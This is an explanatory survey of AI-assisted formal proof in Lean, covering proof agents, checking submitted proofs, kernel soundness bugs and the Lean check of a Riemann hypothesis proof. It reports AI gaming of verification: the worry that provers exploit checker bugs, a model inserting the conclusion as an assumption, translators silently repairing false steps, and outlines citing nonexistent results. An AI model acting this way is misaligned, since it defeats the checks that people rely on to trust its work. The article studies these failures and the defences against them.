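  have hk : A.matrix.conjTranspose k k = A.matrix k k := by rw [hA]
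  have hs : A.matrix.conjTranspose k k = star (A.matrix k k) := by
    exact Matrix.conjTranspose_apply _ _ _
  have hr : star (A.matrix k k) = A.matrix k k := by rw [← hs, hk]
  have hc : (starRingEnd ℂ) (A.matrix k k) = A.matrix k k := hr
  exact Complex.conj_eq_iff_im.mp hc
```

Each `have` states an intermediate claim and proves it before the next begins, so an error points to one short step.

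### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

To get these short steps, Ax-Prover first drafts an outline in English. It turns each step of the outline into a `have` that ends in `sorry`, then replaces the `sorry`s one at a time, checking for Lean errors after each replacement.

Checking each step of a long proof separately can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs. Suppose a proof has twenty steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. If the model writes the whole proof in one go, it succeeds about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰), so it needs about 87 full attempts on average. If Lean checks the steps separately and the model keeps those that pass, it needs an average of 1.25 tries per step, or 25 short tries altogether. Real steps vary in difficulty and are not independent, but the reduction is large whenever the model can keep a correct step while it works on another.

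The way a proof is split into smaller goals may need repair. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes one run of AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system in which a general model writes the outline and can send individual goals to AlphaProof. The problem, open since 1996, comes from a catalogue of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It concerns all sums x + y where x has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and y has only those digits in base 4. The question is whether these sums have positive lower density, where lower density is a measure of how thickly they are spread among the whole numbers.

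The model guessed that the answer was no and wrote an outline with four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes but not the fourth, which stated that the density is zero and therefore contained most of the difficulty. The model then replaced this lemma with smaller claims that together implied it, namely that some power of 3 lies close to some power of 4 and that the sums leave gaps at such places. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved all six goals in under three minutes, and the system's validator accepted the finished proof.

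Many outlines never get that far. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined failed runs, they often found the whole difficulty of the problem in a single unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words. The model still did this when told not to. Other outlines relied on "established results" from the literature that did not exist. An outline can therefore be no closer to a proof even when nearly all its lemmas are proved.

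Lemmas also keep a model's context short. Numina-Lean-Agent repeatedly got stuck on the central lemma of Putnam problem A5. Liu and colleagues suspected that the context had become too long, so they gave the lemma to a separate subagent, though the problem still took 34 hours.

While helping two experts formalise a research paper, the same agent noticed that a lemma was false in dimension zero and added a condition to exclude that case. A human author would do the same with a lemma, but an agent must not change the final theorem this way. AlphaProof Nexus marks the parts of the file that the agent may edit, and its validator checks that the agent has not changed the problem statement unsafely.

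### Cost, reproducibility and dependence on Mathlib

Breen and colleagues estimate that running Ax-Prover on a thousand problems costs about $4,000, compared with $2,000 for Kimina-Prover and $300 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, two models trained for Lean. But the trained models had one attempt at each proof, while a single Ax-Prover attempt could include 200 calls to its model. Developers often give trained provers hundreds of attempts per problem. With 1,024 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 would cost about $307,000 for the same thousand problems.

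The software around a model can affect cost as much as the model does. Numina-Lean-Agent had a budget of about $1,000 for problem A5, though it may not have spent all of it. Moalla and colleagues solved the same problem for $81.52, using only GPT-5.2 in their simple loop. In another test, they gave their loop and AxProverBase, an agent that writes a complete new proof after each round of errors, the same Gemini model and a limit of $20 per problem. Their loop solved 69 of 100 problems, and AxProverBase solved 18. Their loop makes small edits to a single working file, so it can reuse earlier context cheaply.

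Repeating the search that found a proof is harder than rechecking the proof. AlphaProof's models are not public, and agents usually depend on commercial models that their owners can change or withdraw. Open weights make the search easier to repeat, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2 needed eight high-end graphics processors. A company that used to host it now redirects users to a different model.

Rechecking a proof requires the right version of Lean and Mathlib. Timothy Chow, a participant in the AlphaProof forum thread, copied a published proof into Lean and got an error because the `field_simp` tactic had changed since AlphaProof used it. Wieser, one of AlphaProof's developers, told him where to find the original version.

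Trained provers can also be out of date, because they learn Mathlib as it was when their training data was collected. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025, used a lemma name that Mathlib had deprecated in March. An agent can search the current library instead. Searching also helps when a file defines its own concepts, as the `Observable` file does. The agent Ax-Prover proved 96% of a set of quantum theory problems with such definitions, compared with 61% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 57% for Kimina-Prover. Agents can still fail on type conversions that textbooks leave unstated. Numina-Lean-Agent once failed completely on a conversion from real numbers to non-negative real numbers, and succeeded only after a revised workflow handled such conversions in advance.

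### Do general models now beat provers tuned for Lean?

Several recent comparisons favour general models over provers tuned for Lean. *ProofGap* (2026) gave models proofs with a single missing step and allowed eight attempts to fill each gap. GLM-5.2, the weakest general model tested, filled 65.00% of the gaps, while the best Lean prover filled 39.64%. Moalla and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general model with open weights, in their loop. It solved 43 of the 100 algebra problems in FATE-X, compared with the 34 that Mistral AI reports for Leanstral 1.5. On 100 research conjectures with known solutions, it matched AlphaProof's total of 50 for an estimated 30 cents or less per problem, and eventually solved 64.

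But in *TaoBench* (2026), general models did worse than the tuned prover Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and several smaller tuned provers on problems that used Mathlib's definitions. When the same problems used the mathematician Terence Tao's definitions, the general models matched or beat Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. The paper attributes this to the general models' better use of the examples in the prompt, not to greater skill at proving. *MathAdv* likewise found only modest accuracy for GPT-5.4.

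Access to Lean probably explains part of the disagreement. On a mixed set of competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4 proved 5% on its own and 51% inside Ax-Prover, which gives it access to Lean, while two tuned provers proved 28% and 31%. Many of the tuned provers are also small models from 2025, so the comparisons do not separate the effect of training from the effects of size and age. The makers of the general models do not publish their training data, so these models may have been trained on a great deal of Lean, or even on the test problems.

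Small tuned models could still be worth using if they are cheaper. By Mistral AI's own figures, Leanstral 1.5 beats Claude Opus 4.6 at one-seventh of the cost on tasks from a large Lean project. On the Putnam problems, however, Leanstral 1.5 solves 587 at about $4 per problem, while DeepSeek V4 Flash solves 598 at a cost Moalla and colleagues estimate at $1.08 per problem.

Specialised search still seems to have an advantage on the hardest problems. A basic version of AlphaProof Nexus, which used a general model and Lean but not AlphaProof, solved all nine Erdős problems that the full system had solved, but it cost more on the harder ones. On the problem about sums in bases 3 and 4, all sixteen attempts by Moalla and colleagues ended with Lean running out of time.

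## Checking that a submitted proof is valid

Someone who claims to have a formal proof usually publishes a folder of Lean files. If the author is a colleague who wants to avoid mistakes, a reader can compile the folder, list the axioms and read the theorem statement. A stranger's proof of a famous conjecture needs stricter checks, as does a proof from an AI system trained to get proofs accepted.

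### Compiling the project and listing its axioms

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for people who announce proofs, asks for a complete project, because a single file does not record which versions of Lean and Mathlib it needs. The command `lake build` compiles the project. If the build ends without errors, Lean has found no faulty step in the files it compiled. Those files have to include the one with the main theorem. If the rest of the project doesn't import that file, the build can succeed without Lean checking the proof.

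Compiling a very large proof may take unusual hardware. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the code until he saw it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

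A proof that builds successfully may still contain `sorry`, so the next step is to run `#print axioms` on the main theorem. The guidelines allow only the three standard axioms in the output, which rules out both unfinished steps and axioms the author has added.

This rule excludes some proofs written in good faith. Lean can check a long calculation quickly by compiling and running it as a program, but the proof then depends on an extra axiom. Anyone who accepts that axiom has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

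### Matching the theorem with a trusted statement

Code that passes these checks may still prove a different theorem from the one its author announced. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for around 38 of those 290 does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers.

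Reading a theorem may not be enough to tell what it means. Lean lets authors redefine the natural numbers or the meaning of a plus sign, so a theorem can look exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem but mean something else.

To rule this out, the person checking the proof writes a short reference file, often called the challenge. It imports only trusted libraries and has `sorry` in place of the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, which Mathlib already states, two lines are enough:

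```lean
import Mathlib
theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
```

A program then looks for a theorem with the same name in the submission and checks that its statement is identical. It also compares every definition the statement uses, directly or indirectly. If the submission defined `RiemannHypothesis` differently, or gave the usual name to a different zeta function, the comparison would fail even if the theorem's statement looked the same.

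SafeVerify, which Mistral AI adapted to train its prover, compares two compiled Lean files in this way. It also checks the axioms and rechecks the proofs with the kernel. Comparator, a tool from the Lean FRO, also protects against harmful code by building the submission in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer. It then compares an exported copy of the submission with the challenge. Anthropic called Comparator "the standard validation tool" when it announced an earlier result about the zeta function.

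Neither tool can check whether the challenge has the right meaning. In another example from Xena, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Confirming that a proof matches a challenge nobody has read would add little assurance.

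### Why the check should not run the author's code

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, and compiling a Lean file can run programs that its author wrote. Authors use this to create tactics and notation. But code from an unknown source could also damage the reader's computer, so Buzzard put Anthropic's files in a sandbox.

Such code could also make a faulty proof look valid. While Lean compiles a file, the author's programs run in the same process that records which theorems have passed and prints messages, and they could interfere with it. `#print axioms` normally runs in that process too, so its output is good evidence against honest mistakes but weaker evidence against deliberate deception.

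An AI system can cause the same problem without any such intention, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward. So far the risk seems mostly theoretical. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO has seen AI agents try to exploit bugs in Lean only when someone explicitly asked them to, and he dismisses the apparent exceptions as publicity stunts. But Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that the worry grew as AI systems wrote longer proofs, because people wondered whether exploiting a bug might be easier for an agent than proving the theorem.

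De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, argues that the kernel must be able to reject a bad proof on its own, in a separate process. He rejects a proposed remedy, restricting what authors can program in Lean, because an attacker could bypass the part of Lean that enforced the restriction.

Lean can export a finished development as plain data, which contains every definition, statement and proof term but no tactics, notation or programs. Nothing in this data can run. A checker reads it from the beginning and recomputes the type of each term, without relying on anything that happened while the project compiled.

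Lean 4.35 introduced `lake check`, a command that exports a project and runs the official kernel on the result inside a sandbox. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a stricter setting also runs four other checkers. This setting adds a version of the official kernel that stops if the computer's memory becomes corrupted, whereas the ordinary version might continue and give a wrong answer.

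### The kernel's own bugs

Rechecking an export doesn't help if the kernel has a soundness bug, which is a bug that lets it accept false proofs. For many years people found very few of these in Lean, but that changed in the summer of 2026, when AI models had become good at finding them.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. A week-old copy of nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust, also accepted it. But the proof was invalid. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within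 an hour and then released corrected versions.

The bug affected data types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a type into simpler ones, and it sometimes dropped part of the definition without checking it. Someone writing ordinary Lean could not have exploited this by accident, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the same part and reports the error. Only a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel could bypass that stage. De Moura classifies the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

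Nanoda did not have this bug, but the old copy of nanoda had a different one, and the false proof exploited both. Nanoda's bug had been public and fixed for about a week when Gopinathan reported Lean's. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

After this incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean FRO search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. They found several more mistakes, which the developers fixed. Nanoda caught all of them, and as with the Collatz bug, an author could reach them only by programming Lean itself.

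### What agreement between checkers adds

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz incident with scepticism about independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had detected an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that then fails to start as well.

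Two days later de Moura published the results of the search with OpenAI, which weaken this objection. A proof that exploited any of those further bugs would have passed the official kernel but failed nanoda. A current copy of nanoda would also have rejected the Collatz proof. But the bugs came from a deliberate search, so Paulson may still be right that no second checker had ever exposed a false theorem that people believed.

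Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* repeats the usual argument for using several checkers, which is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. The argument is strongest when the checkers were written independently. Mario Carneiro's checker Lean4lean copied the official kernel's treatment of data types and had the same bug, so its agreement would have added nothing in the Collatz case. The argument is also weaker when an author can search for a proof that gets past both checkers. A reader therefore needs current versions of checkers that differ in design more than a large number of similar ones. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of Lean checkers and tests, had 36 checkers by December 2026.

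A stronger safeguard is a checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness. Breitner first tried a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow to be practical. His later checker, con-leche, relies instead on a single proof that covers every run in advance. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a development, everything in it can be interpreted as true statements about sets. A contradiction has no such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one.

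This also answers the worry that Lean's logic might be inconsistent, as long as set theory is consistent. Two sources of error remain. The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof, so a kernel bug could in principle have let a mistake through. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and supporting software, which may have bugs. To reduce the second risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a verification tool to prove that the new program, con-ron, follows con-leche's method. Rust's compiler is unlikely to have exactly the same bug as Lean's.

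Only con-leche and con-ron have finished soundness proofs, though news reports about the Riemann hypothesis often list all these checkers together. Nanoda has no soundness proof. In October de Moura expected the proof for lean4lean to take a few more months. By 3 December Breitner had heard rumours that AI had completed the underlying theory, but nobody had published it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

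The zeta function, which is closely related to the distribution of prime numbers, is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians call these zeros trivial. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. He also posted a four-page note but no readable version of the proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages.

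Alpöge says that he chose to adapt Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, and that he found a chain of transformations to replace a technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and supplied other crucial steps, some of which Alpöge has not yet mastered.

His limited understanding of the proof made the formal checks especially important. The same newspaper expected them to take weeks, but they took about a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began running them on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the result of each check and the files needed to repeat it.

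#### The statement

Alpöge did not have to write the formal statement because Mathlib already had one, from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The definition requires every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero to have real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a trivial zero. It gives the trivial zeros as −2(n + 1) for natural numbers n, so that the list starts at −2 and not at 0. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, and Mathlib assigns it a junk value.

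Alpöge's main file contains this theorem and four others. One of the four extends the claim to all Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes the zeta function. Alpöge and the press call this the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians also use that name for conjectures about much wider families, which the Lean theorem does not cover.

#### The build, the axioms and the comparison

Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules (Lean's term for files) without an error. Every file in his compiled copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, so the submission did not come with an altered Mathlib in which the Riemann hypothesis meant something else. The five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and neither Alpöge's code nor Mathlib declared any new ones.

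For the comparison, Sutherland used a challenge file that imported only Mathlib and contained the five statements without proofs. Con-leche's comparison mode, which works independently of Comparator, matched all five theorems with the challenge. Sutherland also tested whether he could use Alpöge's theorem to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). This is a useful extra check on the definition, since a faulty version of the hypothesis would probably not imply those statements.

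#### The checkers

The exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes of plain data. The table gives the results from Sutherland's log, with the running times he recorded.

| Checker | Finished soundness proof? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, on the compiled modules | no | accepted all 175,187 |
| Lean's kernel, on the full export | no | still running on 22 November |
| nanoda, on the full export | no | accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
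| lean4lean, on the compiled modules | no | accepted all 175,187 |
| con-leche, on the full export | yes | accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-ron, on the full export | yes | older version could not process the file |

Lean4lean at first stopped on five modules because their long calculations exceeded its default step limit, and it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The copy of con-ron that came with Lean did not support one of the data types in the proof, so it gave no verdict, which does not mean it found an error. The bundled copy of con-leche had the same limitation, so Sutherland used a newer one.

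Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, which uses the same family of models that helped write the proof. This is less of a concern because the verdicts come from the checkers, and dozens of other people have compiled the library and obtained the same export file. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also repeated the checks and found no errors. Nanoda is particularly useful here because its author wrote it separately from both Lean's kernel and con-leche.

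#### The joint statement and the unfinished runs

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on 21 November and endorsed by the Lean FRO, expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct. It goes through four criteria that Buzzard had proposed nine days earlier: the statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Both Comparator and con-leche had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis.

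The joint statement also says that Lean's official kernel and con-ron had checked the export, which seems to conflict with Sutherland's log. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), two runs were still unfinished in his update of 22 November. One was the Lean kernel's check of the full export. The other was a complete run of Comparator, which had passed the statement comparison and axiom check but still needed the kernel checks. The most likely explanation is that other members of the community had completed the kernel check on their own machines and had used a newer con-ron. Lean's kernel is slow on a file this size because it cannot divide the work among many processors.

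There is little doubt about the result despite the unfinished runs. Lean's kernel had already accepted every compiled module, and two checkers with separate designs had accepted the full export. For the proof to be wrong, all three would have had to miss an error, including one that has itself been proved sound. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* quotes Sutherland's estimate that the chance of a hidden problem is "approximately zero".

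Proofs may soon become too large for this procedure. Repeating the check with Sutherland's files takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, and at least one Lean project is already about three times as long as Alpöge's. De Moura warned in October that external checkers could not keep up with projects of that size. Lean's developers are working on smaller exports and on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed.

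#### The Clay Mathematics Institute

The Clay Mathematics Institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as "Unsolved" on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Institute had found no fault with the proof, but its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it will consider awarding the million-dollar prize. A Lean library on a personal website doesn't yet meet the first condition. Rubinstein has published a draft that explains the mathematical methods to other specialists, and Alpöge intends to write a proper account.

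## Checking an informal argument by translating it

AI systems still write most of their reasoning in ordinary language, where errors are easy to miss. The First Proof challenge gave language models mathematics research questions, and they quickly produced dozens of solutions. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few were correct and most were wrong in subtle ways.

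One way to check an informal argument is to have a model translate it into Lean and a prover try to prove the translation. A user can then accept or reject the answer, or rank answers that passed above those that did not. The translation may cover only the final answer or every step of the argument.

### Checking the final answer

Suppose a model has to work out how many dromedaries are in a herd of camels and dromedaries with 180 heads and 304 humps. Camels have two humps and dromedaries have one. The model answers 56. Together, the question and the answer make a claim that Lean can check:

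```lean
example (c d : ℕ) (heads : c + d = 180) (humps : 2 * c + d = 304) :
    d = 56 := by omega
```

The `omega` tactic proves this, and it would fail if the answer were 62. How the model arrived at 56 makes no difference.

In *Don’t Trust* (2024), Zhou, Staats and colleagues tested this method on such problems in Isabelle. Google's Minerva model wrote 64 solutions to each problem. A language model combined the question with each solution's answer and translated the resulting claim ten times. Minerva also turned each solution into a formal outline, and Isabelle's automatic tools tried to fill in the details. A solution passed if the tools succeeded for any of its ten translations. The final answer was the most common one among the passing solutions, or among all 64 if none passed.

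On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a plain majority vote got 67.2% right. The method raised this to 71.4% when Minerva translated the claims and to 79.4% when GPT-3.5 did, so a better translator helped a great deal. On algebra problems from school competitions, accuracy rose only from 60.8% to 63.2%. In number theory, most of the benefit came from checking answers rather than arguments. With Minerva as translator, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.9%, and it still reached 29.2% without the outlines.

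Zhou and colleagues also tried to filter out bad translations. They replaced each claim's conclusion with a contradiction and discarded the claim if Isabelle could still prove it, because its hypotheses must then conflict. As a second filter, they asked the language model whether each translation was faithful. Removing either filter lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points.

### Checking each step

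A wrong argument can reach a right answer. Take the solution "2x + 3 = 17, so 2x = 16, so x = 7". The answer is correct and would pass, but a translation of the separate steps exposes the mistake:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h : 2 * x + 3 = 17) : 2 * x = 16 := by linarith -- fails
example (x : ℝ) (h : 2 * x = 16) : x = 7 := by linarith          -- fails
```

*Safe* (2025) checks reasoning this way in Lean 4. When a solution transforms an inequality, for example, the old inequality becomes the premise and the new one becomes the goal. The translating model may also mark a step as needing no check or as too hard for Lean. Such a step gets no verdict, so Lean may find no errors in a solution after checking only part of it.

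*ProofFlow* first maps which steps depend on which, then turns each step into a Lean lemma. This helps preserve the structure of the original argument. Otherwise a prover might reach the same conclusion by a different route, which would show that the conclusion is true but not that the argument was sound. Even when every step is valid, the steps may not prove the conclusion, as when an argument handles positive x correctly but omits negative x.

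### When the translator repairs the mistake

Developers train translators on correct mathematics and often reward them for Lean that compiles or that a prover can prove. Such a translator may correct an error or fill a gap in the text, so the formal version passes even though the informal argument was wrong.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction. They took 12,784 steps from 1,179 solutions that people had judged free of errors, and had GPT-5.2 alter each step to make it false. Eight translators put both versions of each step into Lean, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to prove and to refute each translation. If it proved the translation of a false step, the translator had changed the meaning. This test needs no reference translation, but it depends on the altered steps being false. A panel of three language models judged that 97.8% of them were.

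In one case the premise was 3ˣ = 5, and the alteration changed a correct value of 45 to 51. A translator called Kimina had treated x as a real number in the correct version, but in the altered version it made x a natural number. The effect is easy to see in a claim of the same kind:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h : (3:ℝ)^x = 5) : (3:ℝ)^(x + 2) = 51 := by sorry -- false
example (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x + 2) = 51 := by sorry         -- provable
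```

No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the second claim holds for an empty reason.

All four translators trained specifically for the task had high rates of silent correction. Goedel, the best of them on correct steps, was also the most likely to fix false ones on the three harder sets of problems. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, fixed false steps much less often. The true rates of unfaithful translation are probably higher than measured, because DeepSeek-Prover-V2 sometimes neither proves nor disproves a translation. The test would also miss a translator that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1.

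Zhou and colleagues' contradiction filter would catch the natural-number version of the 3ˣ example. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports that checks for contradictory hypotheses, together with numerical tests, found errors that every language-model judge had missed. But these checks work only on complete proofs or on theorems that a computer can evaluate numerically.

Models sometimes decline to give a definite answer rather than force a proof. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, each with premises in English and a conclusion to judge true, false or uncertain. When the models wrote the translation and proof together and could choose their answer, they gave no definite answer in 27–43% of cases. Their definite answers were right 94–98% of the time.

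Kim and colleagues then had the models finalize the translation before proving the conclusion. This was supposed to prevent tampering, but the accuracy of definite answers fell to 70–91%. GPT-5 added an assumption during the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs, and in most of the cases examined, the new assumption was the conclusion itself. Comparing the files from the two stages reveals such additions. DeepSeek-R1 instead made its errors in the initial translation, which has no earlier file to compare it with. In a single-pass run, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the language model checking its work did not flag the error.

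### How often translators follow an altered proof

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested translators on whole proofs. They used 244 competition problems from the miniF2F collection and 500 from MATH-500, each with a correct informal proof. They made 2,637 small edits, each of which changed a number, reversed a symbol such as ≤ or +, or deleted the reason for a step while keeping its result. Number and symbol edits could be in either the statement or the proof. A faithful translation should reproduce the edit even if the edit makes the proof wrong.

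Only two of the seven models, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, were built to translate proofs. Four were provers prompted to translate, and the last was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model. A language model judged whether each output followed the edit or went back to the original. The table gives the percentage of outputs on miniF2F that followed the edit, leaving out those the judge could not classify.

| Model | Number changed in statement | Number changed in proof | Reason for a step deleted |
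|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 82.9 | 7.3 | 42.6 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 75.0 | 5.3 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 66.3 | 8.3 | 25.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 58.9 | 10.1 | 37.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.8 | 4.1 | 21.4 |
| ProofBridge | 78.6 | 39.4 | 13.6 |
| ProofFlow | 52.8 | 32.6 | 28.6 |

Over both sets of problems, the five models not built for the task kept an average of 6.3% of the number and symbol edits in proofs when translating them into Lean. ProofBridge kept 41.8% and ProofFlow 26.1%. In one altered proof that said "rewrite 4 as 5²", ProofBridge wrote 2² instead of 5². The smallest model's good score on proofs with deleted reasons is misleading, since about two-thirds of its outputs counted as faithful contained no proof.

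Most models followed edits to the statement far more often than edits to the argument. Checking an answer is therefore safer than checking an argument, because if the formal statement is right, a repaired proof still shows that the answer is correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a worrying exception because it usually restored the original statement too.

A translation that leaves out the original proof's error can still fail to compile for other reasons. But compiling was weak evidence that the original proof was correct. On miniF2F, 46.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations compiled when the proof was correct, and 48.5% compiled when one of the proof's numbers had been changed. ProofBridge's rates were 37.3% and 36.1%. Only ProofFlow's rate fell noticeably, from 26.6% to 17.4%.

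Gui and colleagues also had two language models reword the correct proofs in four styles without changing the mathematics. A Lean translation counted as a success only if it compiled and matched both the statement and the proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's success rate ranged from 1.2% on the original wording to 12.7% on one rewording, while ProofBridge's fell from 21.3% to as low as 17.6%. Wording was only a small part of the instability, because in repeated runs of ProofBridge on miniF2F, two outputs for the same text disagreed 18.4% of the time, compared with 20.1% for two different wordings.

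The study has several limitations. It covers competition and undergraduate mathematics in Lean 4, with one output per input in the main tests. ProofBridge ran without its retrieval component, and the models differ in size and training. A language model judge assigned the labels, although a manual check of 150 found only two that might be wrong. For number and symbol edits in proofs, the judge could classify between 11% and 85% of outputs, depending on the model tested and the edit. The prompt asked for Lean that compiles and did not tell the models to preserve errors. Adding that instruction, or training the models on flawed proofs, might give better results.

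### Why a correct argument can fail

A failed check is weak evidence that an argument is wrong, because translations of correct proofs often fail to compile. Sometimes another attempt succeeds. When Gui and colleagues let ProofBridge try eight times on each miniF2F input, the share with at least one output that compiled rose from 37.9% to 87.3%.

Other failures will recur no matter how often the translator tries. Rammal and colleagues think most current research would take a prohibitive amount of preparation to formalise, because Mathlib has gaps in areas such as differential geometry.

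A translation can also make a true claim false. Zhou and colleagues point out that 1 − 2 + 3 can come out as 3 instead of 2 in Isabelle, because its natural-number subtraction stops at 0. Lean's does the same. *Ground False* audited 367 published formal statements from ProofNet and found that 28% were mathematically false and another 27% were unfaithful in some other way. So even if Lean proves the opposite of a translated claim, someone still has to find out whether the mistake is in the original or in the translation.

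### How much a pass or a fail should change confidence

Suppose a model's answers are right 70% of the time, and the check passes 50% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. The check passes 350 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so 96% of the answers that pass are right (350/365). The other 350 right answers and 285 wrong ones fail, so 55% of the answers that fail are still right (350/635).

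The same calculation with other assumed rates gives quite different results:

| Assumed situation | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Chance of being right after a pass | Chance of being right after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful translator | 50% | 5% | 96% | 55% |
| Translator that often repairs errors | 50% | 25% | 82% | 61% |
| Topic that Mathlib barely covers | 10% | 1% | 96% | 68% |
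| Easy topic with good tools | 95% | 5% | 98% | 11% |

A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones. In the first row, a right answer is ten times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so a pass raises the odds from 7:3 to 70:3. If the rates are equal, neither a pass nor a failure changes the odds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates were nearly equal when it had to translate proofs with an altered number.

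Repeated attempts make both right and wrong answers more likely to pass. If a wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing on each try and the tries are independent, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. A right answer with a 50% chance per try will almost certainly pass at least once. Confidence that a passing answer is right falls from 96% with one try to 85% with ten. Real attempts are not independent, since a translator may repeat the same mistake or lack the same definition every time.

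Except on easy topics, it therefore makes more sense to use this check to rank answers than to reject the ones that fail it. A user could start with the answers that passed and send the rest for another attempt or human review.

### Where the method works

The method works best in areas where people already agree on how to write claims formally. Such areas include much of school and undergraduate mathematics, logic problems with explicit premises, and parts of science with an agreed mathematical form, such as quantum theory. For a scientific theory, Lean can check what follows from it, but only experiments can show whether it describes the world.

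Contracts are harder to check this way. *Know Your Limits* compared ways of judging whether a conclusion follows from real contract text. Language models that did the formal-style reasoning themselves were the most accurate, but they often relied on assumptions not in the text. An automatic solver applied to a formal translation accepted fewer conclusions. This stricter reading isn't obviously better, because lawyers also rely on unstated assumptions when they read a contract.

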